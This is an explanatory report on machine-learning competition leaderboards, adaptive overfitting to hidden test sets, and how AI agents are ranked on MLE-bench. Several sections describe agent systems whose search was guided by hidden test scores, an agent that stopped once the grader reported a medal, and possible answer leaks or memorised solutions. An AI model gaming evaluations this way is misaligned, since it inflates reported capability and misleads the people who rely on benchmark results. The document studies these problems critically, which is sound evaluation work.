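# Machine-learning competition leaderboards as a measure of state-of-the-art performance, and overfitting to their hidden test sets

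## How competition leaderboards work and what adaptive overfitting is

In a machine-learning competition, an organiser publishes a prediction problem and entrants build computer models to solve it. The organiser keeps the correct answers secret, scores every entry with the same formula on the same examples, and ranks the entrants on a leaderboard. Skilled people often work on one problem for months, so the final leaderboard records the best anyone could do at the time. Researchers use these records to judge new methods and AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps to complete a task.

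Competitors submit many entries and see a score after each one. If they keep whatever raises the score, they may end up with a model that fits the particular test examples better than it fits the problem in general. This is adaptive overfitting, which arises because developers choose later models in response to scores on the same test set.

### From training data to final ranking

A typical recent case is the knee challenge that the Radiological Society of North America ran in 2026 on Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (Kooklan, 2026) analyses one entry. Entrants received 4,407 knee MRI examinations as training data. Nearly all came with only a radiologist's written report, but for 58, specialists had also marked the presence or absence of 12 findings, such as a torn ligament. The task was to predict those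 findings in a hidden test set, a separate group of examinations whose expert labels the organiser withheld. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over the 12 findings. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The final ranking included 6,299 teams.

A careful team compares most of its models on a validation set, which it holds back from its labelled data, and submits only the models that do well there. In the older format, the organiser releases the test inputs without their answers, and entrants upload a file of predictions. In some newer contests, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, Kaggle withholds the inputs as well and swaps in the real test set only when the entrant's code runs. Entrants to the knee challenge submitted code in this way, with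 a limit of nine hours to run.

Kaggle also divides the hidden test set into a public part and a private part. Its server scores each submission on both, but during the contest it shows only the public score, which feeds the public leaderboard. The private scores stay hidden until the deadline and then decide the final ranking, called the private leaderboard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) explains that Kaggle usually shuffles the two parts together at random so that entrants cannot tell which examples count for which ranking. In forecasting contests, Kaggle splits the data by date instead. About 70% of the knee test set was private, compared with 55% in *Fake or Real* (2025) and 67% in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), two contests from the European Space Agency. Hugging Face's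 *Understanding the leaderboard* describes the same two-part design for the company's platform.

Organisers also limit submissions. Both space contests allowed three a day, with the stated aim of preventing overfitting, while *The 1st AI Children Challenge* (2026) allowed ten. Contests can still receive many submissions. In a Kaggle contest on finding gravitational-wave signals, described in *Learning to detect continuous gravitational waves* (2025), 936 teams made about 30,000 in three months. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) reports that the organisers saw some evidence that entrants had opened several accounts to get round the limit, but could not prove it and took no action.

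Finally, each team nominates its entries for the private ranking, normally without seeing the private scores. Teams can choose up to two entries in the space contests and one in the children's challenge. One set of organisers first planned to reveal the private scores early and let entrants pick their best. They dropped the idea because it would have favoured those with many varied entries, as gorinars told participants in *ANNOUNCEMENT*. In at least one contest on the DrivenData platform, however, every submission counted, and a team's best private score became its result, according to a staff reply in *Increase submissions limit*.

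### Where the format came from

Shared tests are half a century older than Kaggle. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces them to 1959, when Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 characters from 50 writers. Highleyman later mailed the data on punch cards to Woody Bledsoe, who doubted the poor results Highleyman had got with one of Bledsoe's methods. Bledsoe trained on 40 writers, tested on the other ten, and got an error rate of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow used the same division and got 41.7%. Because both tested on the same ten writers, easier handwriting could not explain the difference. From 1986, the American defence research agency DARPA built a speech-recognition programme on the idea, with shared data from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and grades based on performance. The Netflix Prize, which opened in 2006 and offered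 a million dollars for better predictions of film ratings, already had a divided hidden test. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* recounts that Netflix randomly split 2.8 million withheld ratings into a "quiz" set for the leaderboard and a "test" set whose scores only Netflix knew, and accepted one upload a day. The ImageNet challenge in image recognition ran yearly from 2010 to 2017, and a neural network's wide winning margin there in 2012 helped start the current era of deep learning. Kaggle, founded in 2010, turned the format into a service that any organisation could use.

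### How precisely a test set measures

A test score estimates how well a model would do on all the cases the problem could produce, which nobody can observe directly. Let D be the distribution of examples and S a test set of n examples drawn at random from D. For a model f, the test loss L_S(f) is its average error on S, and the true loss L_D(f) is its expected error on a new example from D. In simple classification, the loss is the share of wrong answers, or one minus the accuracy.

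The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is √(p(1−p)/n). For a model with 90% accuracy and a test set of 10,000 examples, this is 0.3 percentage points, so about 95% of such test sets would give a score between 89.4% and 90.6%. With 100 examples, the standard error is 3 points. Splitting the test set makes each score less precise. If 3,000 examples are public and 7,000 private, the standard errors are about 0.55 and 0.36 points, and a model's two scores can easily differ by a point without any overfitting.

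A more cautious calculation makes no assumption about how accurate the model is. For a single model fixed before anyone looks at S, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr( |L_S(f) − L_D(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives ε of about 0.014. With 95% confidence, then, the score lies within 1.4 points of the truth. For k models, all fixed in advance, one adds up their separate chances of a misleading score (the union bound). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state the result:

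Pr( some model among the k is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n).

For k = 35,000, roughly the number of submissions to the busiest accuracy-scored contest that Roelofs and colleagues examined, the margin at 95% confidence grows only to about 2.7 points, and it covers all 35,000 scores at once. Because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm, testing thousands of models widens it only a little, provided that nobody chose any of them by looking at the scores of the others.

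In a real contest, competitors choose models after seeing the scores of earlier submissions, so the models are not fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt write the t-th submission as f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_(t−1), R_(t−1)), a function of all earlier submissions and the scores R that the leaderboard returned for them. Hoeffding's inequality requires test examples drawn independently of the model, but f_t depends on the test examples through the earlier scores. Adding up the error probabilities of k submissions does not fix this, because with a different test set S the competitor would have seen different scores and submitted different models. A list of models fixed in advance would have to include every model that any sequence of scores could have led to, and its length grows exponentially with the number of submissions.

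Suppose a task has two possible answers, the test set has 10,000 examples, and the leaderboard shows unrounded accuracy. If a competitor changes one prediction and resubmits, the score rises or falls by 0.01 percentage points, which reveals the correct answer for that example. After 100 such submissions, a competitor who started at 90% will have corrected about ten mistakes and gained 0.1 percentage points, but the model will be no better on new cases. The method is slow, and a leaderboard that rounds to three decimals would usually hide a single change, which is one reason Kaggle limits the precision of scores as well as the number of submissions. Ordinary competitors do something milder, such as trying two settings and keeping the one with the higher public score, but they are also using information about the test answers. Richard Duda and Peter Hart described the problem in a 1973 textbook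 and named it "training on the testing data".

### The adaptivity gap

Roelofs and colleagues define the adaptivity gap as

L_D(f) − L_S(f),

the true loss of a model minus its loss on the test set to which its developer adapted it. A positive gap means that the score flatters the model. If a classifier gets 8% of the test examples wrong but would get 9% of new ones wrong, the gap is one point. For scores where higher is better, such as accuracy or AUC, the order of subtraction reverses.

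The two losses differ even for a model fixed in advance, because S is finite. This difference averages out to zero over many random test sets, but adaptation biases it toward making the model look better than it is.

Researchers can also use the two-part test set to estimate overfitting. The true loss L_D(f) is unknown, but competitors get no feedback from the private set before the deadline, so the private loss can stand in for it. Private loss minus public loss then approximates the gap between true and public loss. Roelofs and colleagues applied this method to 120 past competitions. It assumes that both parts come from the same distribution (an i.i.d. split) and that competitors did not adapt to the private examples in some other way, such as by studying the unlabelled inputs.

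Reporting scores on a test set can leak information about it, whatever the set is called. The ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract reasoning puzzles, kept 100 evaluation tasks secret, but by 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites this as a slow leak of information, a risk the organisers acknowledged. With only 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

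### Other reasons a score fails to hold up

A model can do worse after a competition than its score suggested even without adaptive overfitting, most often because luck helps decide who comes first. If 1,000 equally good teams each submitted one model and received no feedback, their scores would still differ, and the top score would probably overstate the winner's true performance. The bound for models fixed in advance covers this case, but not adaptive overfitting. Ranks are less stable than scores. In the knee challenge, 1,297 teams had a private score of exactly 0.942 and another 287 had 0.943. Kooklan's final entry copied a published combination of models with one small correction, which raised its private score from 0.942 to 0.943 and gave it a displayed rank of 582. When scores are this close, as Roelofs and colleagues point out, noise alone can reorder a leaderboard between its public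 and private versions, a change that competitors call a shake-up.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it meets later. The M5 Forecasting contest, in which teams predicted Walmart sales, had a public period followed by a private one. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, because that improved their public scores and sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years. Sales did not rise in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 plummeted, and other teams climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) presents this as leaderboard tuning that backfired, which is partly right because teams chose the multiplier partly by its public score. But the multiplier failed because the next month was different, and more sales data from the public period would probably still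 have favoured it.

Label leaks come from how the data were prepared. A leak gives a model indirect access to the answers, for example through a file name that correlates with the label, and can inflate even a first submission. It can also distort a team's own validation scores without affecting the leaderboard. Kooklan trained one model on a mixture of labels read from the radiologists' reports and predictions from someone else's image model. That image model used a different split of the training data, so its predictions could carry information about examinations that Kooklan was holding back for validation. On the 58 expert-labelled examinations, the model trained on the mixture scored 0.876, compared with 0.857 for one trained on the report labels alone. On the private set, which the leak could not affect, the model trained on the mixture scored lower, 0.872 compared with 0.877. Kooklan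 does not attribute the reversal to the leak alone, because the training code had also changed between the two models.

The last cause is contamination, the presence of test answers or published solutions in a model's training data. It matters most for language models, which train on large parts of the internet. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, stresses that evaluators therefore do not know what a model has already seen. Competitions make the problem worse when teams publish their solutions, as eight of the ten highest-ranked teams in the knee challenge did after it closed. A model trained on such write-ups can start from the winners' conclusions. Its public and private scores then rise together, so comparing them does not reveal the contamination.

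One model's public and private scores are rarely enough to tell these causes apart. Every submission Kooklan made scored 0.014 to 0.022 lower in AUC on the private set than on the public set. Harder cases in the private set are a more likely explanation than overfitting, because they would lower every model's score by a similar amount. Adaptation should have lowered the scores of the widely copied public ensembles more than the others, since their builders could watch their public scores as they worked. The ensembles fell by about 0.016, from 0.958 to 0.942. Kooklan's crude first entry, which had the least feedback behind it, fell the most, from 0.735 to 0.713, and a model Kooklan submitted only after the deadline fell by 0.014.

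## Ranking AI systems against past human competitors

After a contest ends, anyone with a new method can still use the final leaderboard to see where the method's score would have placed. Researchers have several ways to make this comparison, which differ in who holds the test answers and in how much existing knowledge of the problem could have shaped the new method.

The strictest comparison is to enter the AI system in a live competition, where it faces the same hidden examples, submission limit and deadline as everyone else and has no winning solution online to copy. But a contest takes weeks or months to give a single result, and it can't be rerun with the same competitors. The rivals may also be using AI themselves. In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a ten-day contest they ran in October 2025, whose 29 teams could use any AI tools they liked, so its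 leaderboard ranks people working with AI.

Kaggle accepts late submissions to many closed contests. It scores them on the original hidden test set, called the private test set, but leaves them out of the official ranking. Late entrants can read the winners' write-ups before submitting, and Kaggle shows them their private score at once. A researcher who submits twenty late entries and reports the best is therefore adapting to the private test set, which nobody could do during the contest.

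Testing an AI agent takes hundreds of runs, and new language models appear every few months, so live and late entry are both hard to do at scale. Researchers can instead rebuild old contests on their own machines, with their own copy of the answers, and compare the agent's score with the archived leaderboard. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company OpenAI, did this for 75 Kaggle contests, and many teams that build agents now report results on it.

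### Medals, percentiles and distance from the top

Kaggle awards medals by rank, with cut-offs that depend on the number of teams:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 |
| 250–999 | top 100 | top 50 | top 10 + 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 + 0.2% |

"Top 10 + 0.2%" means ten places plus one more for every 500 teams. In a contest with 1,000 teams, gold goes to the first 12, silver to the next 38 and bronze to the next 50, so a system whose score would have placed 50th would earn the last silver. The medal rate is the share of competitions in which a system's score would have earned at least a bronze medal.

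The percentile rank is the share of leaderboard entries that a score beats. With N entries and a rank of R, it is

(N − R) / (N − 1) × 100.

First place gets 100 and last place gets 0. Rank 50 of 1,000 gives 950/999 × 100, or 95.1.

Chan and colleagues chose medals for their headline figure because the cut-offs vary with the number of teams, which should make a medal mean about the same in every contest. Medals are only loosely comparable, however, since rank 90 of 250 earns a bronze with a percentile rank of 64.3, while rank 150 of 1,000 earns no medal with a percentile rank of 85.1. A medal can also take less skill than people might expect. The same rules would put the bronze cut-off at rank 629 in the knee challenge, which had 6,299 teams. Kooklan's copied public ensemble, with one small correction, had a displayed rank of 582 and would have earned a bronze.

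Luo and colleagues use a slightly different formula, (n + 1 − r)/n, where n is the number of teams that submitted to a challenge and r is the team's rank. The last team gets 1/n, and a team that submitted nothing gets 0. Rank 50 of 1,000 gives 0.951, so the two formulas agree closely when the field is large. Their results show that the rule about missing entries matters much more than the choice of formula.

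A third measure compares a system's score with only the best entry. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares its agent's results with those of Kaggle's first-placed teams. To put different contests on one scale, researchers often compute (s − b)/(t − b), where s is the system's score, b that of a simple baseline and t that of the top entry. The result depends heavily on the baseline. In a contest on predicting the properties of transparent conductors, the baseline had an error of 1.000, the winning team 0.051 and the agent 0.064. The formula gives the agent 98.6%, although its error was about 25% larger than the winning team's.

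### How MLE-bench rebuilds old contests

Chan and colleagues started from the 5,673 completed contests in Kaggle's public archive. They excluded contests organised by community members, which Kaggle vets less closely, leaving 586. They then screened these by hand, with at least two machine-learning engineers checking every contest in the final set. They kept a contest only if it called for current machine-learning skills, stated its problem fully, had a scoring formula that runs offline, and drew its training and test data from the same distribution.

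The 75 remaining contests cover 15 kinds of problem and had offered almost $2 million in prizes. The team sorted them by its estimate of how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. Twenty-two are low in complexity (under two hours), 38 are medium and 15 are high (over ten hours). Seven more contests form a development set, where builders can tune their agents without using the main 75.

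An offline benchmark needs the test answers, and Kaggle often keeps those secret even after a contest closes. For most of the 75 contests, Chan and colleagues therefore made a new test set from the training data that Kaggle had published, usually 10% of it. In a few contests, such as one on detecting insults in online comments, the organisers had released the original answers, so the benchmark uses the original test set. In the other contests, the medal thresholds come from human scores on Kaggle's private test examples, which the agent never sees, while the agent is scored on examples that the humans had for training.

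Ranking AI systems against past human competitors is fair if both were scored on equally hard examples. To check this, the team graded Kaggle's sample submission on both sets of examples and looked for similar scores. A sample submission is usually a file of dummy predictions, so this test can detect a change in the mix of answers but is a weak check on how hard the examples are for a good model. The team also confirmed that gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard, which is better evidence.

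The new test sets are often much smaller than the old ones. In a contest on cassava leaf diseases, the test set shrinks from about 15,000 images to about 2,140, which raises the standard error for a model with 90% accuracy from about 0.25 percentage points to 0.65. In a contest on segmenting kidney images, the new test set has only three images. This noise can push a system above or below a medal threshold. Some of it cancels out over 75 contests, but a system that usually finishes just below the threshold will gain more medals from luck than it loses. The agents also have about a tenth less training data than the humans had, which works slightly against them.

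Chan and colleagues took MLE-bench's medal lines from the private leaderboards because they found that some Kaggle submissions had overfitted to the public ones. They also gave agents less feedback than human competitors get. A Kaggle entrant can often make five submissions a day and see a public score each time. An agent can check its submission file as often as it likes, but it learns only whether the file is valid. Agents may not write predictions by hand or look up other people's solutions, and they have 24 hours for each contest on a machine with one mid-range graphics processor.

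### The rise in medal rate

OpenAI's o1-preview model did best in the original tests, with a medal in 16.9% of attempts. It ran inside AIDE, a program built for Kaggle contests that asks the model for a solution, runs the code, and keeps branching from promising versions until time runs out. The choice of such a program, called a scaffold, had a large effect. The older GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. Those two tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full day. Extra hardware made no clear difference. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a graphics processor and 10.2% with two, and Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use the second one in the logs they read.

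Since then, teams have submitted their own results to the benchmark's public leaderboard, and the table shows some of these entries. Its last column is based on an outside review of the teams' papers and published code, which a commenter posted in the project's GitHub repository in March 2026.

| Date | System | Language model | Medal rate, all 75 | Low complexity | High complexity | Did test scores guide the search? |
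|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% | 35.9% | 11.7% | No |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 22.4% | 48.2% | 18.7% | No |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6% | 55.0% | 21.7% | No |
| Oct 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% | 62.1% | 33.3% | Yes, in the published code |
| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 56.4% | 75.8% | 42.2% | No |
| Feb 2026 | Disarray | four models together | 77.8% | 90.9% | 71.1% | Yes, by the team's own account |
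| Feb 2026 | LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.7% | 77.3% | 40.0% | Yes |
| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | 80.3% | 42.2% | No |
| Feb 2026 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 80.3% | 42.2% | Yes, in the published code |
| Mar 2026 | AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.1% | 77.3% | 46.7% | Unknown |

Even without the disputed entries, the rate passes 60%. MLEvolve reached 61.3% in 12 hours per contest, half the usual time. Its code is public, and the reviewer found no use of test scores in it.

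Better models explain only part of the rise. R&D-Agent beat AIDE by five points when both used o1-preview. Systems built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had medal rates from 38.7% to 59.6%, although the top figure belongs to a later Famou-Agent entry, for which the reviewer also reported test-score feedback. Running times ranged from 12 to 36 hours, and the reviewer estimated that the fastest hardware had up to seven times the computing throughput of the slowest. Some systems searched the web during the run for strong models and winning solutions, while others, including MLEvolve, came with prepared recommendations of models for the benchmark's kinds of task. A medal rate on this leaderboard therefore reflects the whole set-up, and a difference of a few points between two entries is weak evidence about their language models.

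In a contest with 1,000 teams, Kaggle awards 12 golds and 50 bronzes, so a competitor with the usual spread of results among strong entrants would win far more bronzes than golds. The o1-preview agent instead won gold in 9.4% of attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for the system behind the Famou-Agent entries, with gold in 22.7% of attempts and bronze in 8.4%. These agents tend either to miss the medals or to finish near the top. One likely reason is that some contests are years old and later methods solve them easily. Chan and colleagues note that o1-preview averaged seven golds, more than the five Kaggle requires for its Grandmaster title, but that the agents had newer techniques than many of the people they beat. Leaked answers would also produce this pattern.

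### Test scores inside the search

Kaggle organisers keep the test answers hidden from competitors. In MLE-bench, teams run the evaluation themselves, with the answers and the grading program on their own machines, and send in the grades. The official checking tool hides the score from the agent, but a team can connect its agent to the full grader instead.

Many recent agents use evolutionary search, in which they keep a pool of candidate programs, score each one, and have a language model modify those that score best. An agent that takes its scores from a validation set works as a careful human competitor does, but if the scores come from the test set, every round of the search adapts the programs to the test answers.

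The argument over this practice became public in February 2026, when *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026) submitted LoongFlow, an agent framework from the Chinese technology company Baidu. A commenter, AtrixTang, had read the code and objected that it graded every candidate program against the test answers and used the results to choose which to develop further. AtrixTang compared this to training on the test set and asked for a separate leaderboard for such systems. Another commenter, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could check entries whose code was secret, and suggested labels on the existing leaderboard instead. The maintainer, Joe Needham, replied that source code was not mandatory and accepted the submission on 20 February. The project then added a warning about leakage to the leaderboard and, within weeks, moved LoongFlow and Disarray to a separate table.

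The March reviewer objected to that decision, arguing that other entries had done the same and stayed on the main table. Famou-Agent 2.0 held first place on that table at the time, and its team had stated that feedback came only from a separate validation set. But the published code for Famou-Agent contained one evaluator for MLE-bench, which graded each candidate on the test answers, scaled the score to between 0 and 1, and added one point for a bronze medal, two for a silver and three for a gold. Someone emptied the repository on 15 March, after the debate had begun, though older copies survived. The code is strong but not conclusive evidence that the system's search used the test answers, because the submitted results may have come from different code. Li and colleagues describe a search that uses evaluators' scores to select which programs to develop, but their description fits both validation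 and test data.

The complaint also named the Leeroo team, whose agent stopped work on a contest as soon as the grader reported any medal. Leeroo had disclosed this in its paper, and its 50.7% result stayed on the main table. Of the 28 entries there, the author counted 15 with complete code, eight with partial material and five with neither code nor a report. Teams that published nothing had kept their places, even though teams that admitted to using test scores had lost theirs. The author proposed returning to a single table, with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test feedback.

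How much such feedback is worth is hard to say, since no team has published the same system's results with and without it on all 75 contests. Chan and colleagues' own data give a rough idea. They measured how often at least one of k independent attempts at a contest wins a medal, a figure they call pass@k. If an agent made n attempts at a contest and c of them won medals, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

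where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that won medals in 2 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 12.5% and a pass@8 of 76.7%. Over all 75 contests, o1-preview's rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. No attempt was better than before. The gain came from counting the successful ones, which someone can identify only by looking at the test result. An agent that keeps working until the grader reports a medal collects part of this gain.

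The leaderboard suggests that test-score feedback is not the main cause of the recent high scores. LoongFlow, which used test scores throughout its search, reached 62.7%, and MLEvolve reached 61.3% without them, though with a larger model from the same family. Disarray scored far higher than both, but it combined four leading models and its team published no code, so nobody outside the team can say what produced the lead.

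Test information can also reach a system in ways that are harder to rule out. In spring 2026, BenMyoung submitted an agent from the company Dalpha in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, with a statement that no test scores had guided it. The agent would have taken first place. After other users pressed for evidence, the team published code from five contests, and the user snl3576 noticed that its validity check called the full grader, which computes the score and the medal. BenMyoung answered that the program discarded the output and told the agent only whether the file was valid, and that a run might make from fewer than five to more than 20 such calls. But the output had gone into a log that the team used for debugging early in development. So even if the agent never saw a score, its builders may have seen some while designing it. The seven development contests exist to prevent this weaker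 form of adaptation.

On 24 April 2026 the maintainers paused submissions while they revised the process. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) mentions the pause and includes a new declaration that the agent received no signals from the held-out test set. It claims medals in 20 of the 22 low-complexity contests, from one run instead of the required three. Its list replaces the official contest on New York taxi fares with a beginners' contest called Spaceship Titanic, in which the agent took gold. The grader gave no medal in the taxi contest because, according to warlockee, it reads the scores the wrong way round. With the official list the count would be 19 of 22, or 86.4%.

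### Faulty tasks

The maintainers also publish a list of known faults in 11 of the 75 contests. In four, material given to the agent with the test inputs reveals the answers, in some cases well enough for a perfect or nearly perfect score. They recommend dropping one of these four. In three other contests, the top score is so close to the median that a tiny change in score can separate a gold medal from no medal. The remaining faults come from the way the benchmark prepares the data. In one contest, for example, the sample submission lacks some of its columns. In a speech-recognition contest, the same speakers appear in both the training and test data, which makes the new test easier than one with unfamiliar voices.

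These faults can explain only a small part of the rise in medal rates. If a system won medals in all four leaking contests purely because of the leaks, its rate would rise by 4/75, or 5.3 percentage points. Including the three crowded contests raises the maximum to 9.3 points, though an agent can lose a medal because of a crowded board as easily as it can gain one. The faults affect the low-complexity set more, which many teams report separately because it is cheaper to run. Five of its 22 contests are on the list, including one with a leak and all three with crowded boards.

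The maintainers have postponed the repairs until a second version of the benchmark, because changing the tasks now would make new results incomparable with existing ones. Until then, an agent that explores its data thoroughly may find and use a leak without intending to cheat. Since April 2025 the leaderboard has marked entries whose agents used leaked test labels, but this too relies on the teams to report it.

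### Contamination tests

Every contest in MLE-bench is public, and so are many of the winning solutions, so Chan and colleagues looked for signs that their models had learned this material during training. They first measured how familiar the model underlying GPT-4o was with each contest. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to the words in a document it has been trained on, so they computed the average probability it gave to the tokens on the contest's main page and in its five most popular discussion posts, which are typically the winners' explanations. They found no correlation between this familiarity and GPT-4o's results.

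MLE-bench also tested GPT-4o on versions of its 75 contest descriptions rewritten by hand to remove any mention of Kaggle, the contest's name and other clues. The model won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The standard errors were 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the true difference could be about two points either way, or about a quarter of the medal rate. The data files were unchanged, so a model could still recognise a famous data set from its column names.

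To check for copying, the team compared the agents' code with the 50 leading public notebooks for each contest and found no medal-winning submission with more than 60% similarity. A language model also checked the logs for rule violations. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as written by hand, but human reviewers found that all of these were false alarms.

These checks can help catch a model that repeats a solution almost word for word, but they can miss one that has learned only the idea behind the winning entry. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good way to detect this. They tested familiarity and rewritten descriptions only on GPT-4o, which won few medals, and they say the results are not guaranteed to hold for later models. There were already signs of memorisation. GPT-4's base model could continue several rows of the data from Kaggle's beginners'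 contest on the *Titanic*, and when the team tried Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the service repeatedly blocked its answers for reciting existing text.

Juneja and colleagues also include the *Titanic* in their comparison, as one of several tasks from outside MLE-bench. All four search methods they tested predicted the survivors with 94% to 98% accuracy, while the best human result they list is 83%. The passengers' fates are historical record, so memorised or leaked answers are a more likely explanation for the gap than a breakthrough in modelling.

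The AI4Code contest, in which entrants had to put the shuffled cells of programming notebooks back in order, shows how difficult a single case can be to judge. The user pjwb-hue went through 190 results from other agents and found none above 0.836, while the bronze threshold was 0.853. Dalpha's agent scored between 0.855 and 0.861 in three runs. pjwb-hue identified six design choices in Dalpha's published code that also appear in the first-placed Kaggle solution from 2022, including feeding a whole notebook to the model at once, and noted that the second-placed team had worked quite differently. pjwb-hue also suggested that a language model trained on public Kaggle material could have reproduced the design without anyone's help. BenMyoung had earlier described the solution as the product of quick experiments on small samples of the data, and did not answer later questions about prompts and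 plagiarism checks. The published code is consistent with either account. A record of the agent's reasoning during the run might settle the matter, but Dalpha had declined to share one.

### Comparisons outside MLE-bench

New contests avoid the contamination problem, at least until someone publishes their solutions. Luo and colleagues created 17 prediction problems for the AgentDS contest, in fields such as insurance and health care. They generated the data themselves and put some of the useful information in images, documents and other files, so that a standard method applied only to the main table would do poorly. After the contest closed, they ran several AI systems without human help and inserted the systems' scores into the ranking of the 29 teams.

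The best system, a data-analysis agent called MorphMind, had an overall score of 0.510 and would have finished ninth. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would have come tenth with 0.458. GPT-5.5 would have come 11th with 0.415, using a single prompt per problem and no chance to revise its work after seeing results. Luo and colleagues conclude that AI alone still falls short of people working with AI. But their ranking is a weak basis for comparing AI with a typical team. The median team scored only 0.156, whereas the average would have been about 0.5 if every team had entered every problem, so many teams must have skipped a large part of the contest and received zeros for it. An AI system that submits something for all 17 problems can pass those teams without beating them on any problem they entered.

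The time limits, by contrast, favoured the teams. The agents had ten minutes for each problem, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem. But the organisers reported each agent's best submitted result from its ten minutes, which gave the agents some benefit from test scores. Because every team was free to use AI, the contest has no group of unaided people to compare with either the agents or the teams.

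AI systems can also be ranked against published research. *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares six agents with 327 published human results on six research problems, including recognizing bird species and forecasting weather data. Each agent worked on each problem for up to 24 hours, once with the relevant papers and code and once without. Agents matched or beat the best human result in ten of the 72 combinations of agent, problem and condition, and eight of those ten were on one problem, classifying emotions in text. On one of the forecasting problems, the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the best human method's.

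Here too the agents got feedback from the test set. Each could submit up to ten solutions and see a score after every one, and Yang and colleagues report the best. The human frontier is also a harder target than a bronze medal, because it is the best result in years of published work on a problem. Most of the agents' designs were familiar, and nearly half had exactly the same main components as an existing human method.

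One of the six agents was MLEvolve, which had won medals in 61.3% of MLE-bench attempts. This time it used a different language model, GPT-5.5, and an older graphics processor. It beat the best human result on emotion classification when working without the papers, but on average over the six problems it ranked last among the agents.

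## What theory guarantees when a hidden test set is reused

An agent that uses test scores to guide its search and a Kaggle competitor who watches the public leaderboard both adapt to one set of examples, at different speeds. Theorists have studied this kind of reuse since 2014 as adaptive data analysis. They ask how large the test set must be for every answer to stay close to its true value, even if the questioner is trying to overfit.

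### Many questions to one sample

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) set out the problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. An organiser holds a sample S of n examples drawn at random from a distribution D. An analyst who cannot see S sends k questions, one at a time. Each question, called a statistical query, is a function that gives every possible example a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants its average over D. The organiser must answer every question to within a tolerance τ, with high probability. A classifier's error rate is a statistical query because it is the average of a function that equals 1 where the classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right. Each submission to a contest scored by accuracy therefore amounts to one statistical query. AUC does not quite fit the definition because it compares pairs of examples.

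If the analyst fixes all k questions before the sample S is drawn, the organiser can report averages on S, and the required n grows with log k / τ². Keeping every score within one percentage point of its true value with 95% confidence takes about 53,000 test examples for 1,000 fixed models and about 88,000 for a million.

If each question may depend on earlier answers, the obvious safe method is to use fresh examples for every question, so the data needed grows in proportion to the number of questions. Reporting exact averages on one reused sample is no better in the worst case. Dwork and colleagues point out that after roughly n well-chosen questions, an analyst can reconstruct nearly all of a sample of n examples, and then ask about a function that is 1 on those examples and 0 elsewhere. The average on the sample is close to 1, while the true average may be close to 0. The analyst can choose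 every question but the last in advance, so a single round of adaptation is enough to cause this error.

### How noise protects the sample

Dwork and colleagues found a better method in research on privacy. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example in the sample changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.01, the change is at most about 1%. Overfitting requires information about the particular examples in the sample, and a differentially private procedure reveals very little of it. The protection also covers anything an analyst computes from the answers, including the next model, so the theorem needs no assumption about how the analyst makes decisions.

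The simplest such procedure adds random noise to each score. Replacing one of n test examples moves an accuracy by at most 1/n, so noise of typical size σ hides the change well if σ is much larger than 1/n. Each answer then has a privacy loss of about 1/(nσ). The losses from k answers add up to roughly √k/(nσ), because random losses partly cancel, and the gap between sample and truth is at most a constant times this total. To keep the gap below τ with noise no larger than τ, the organiser needs

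n ≈ √k / τ²,

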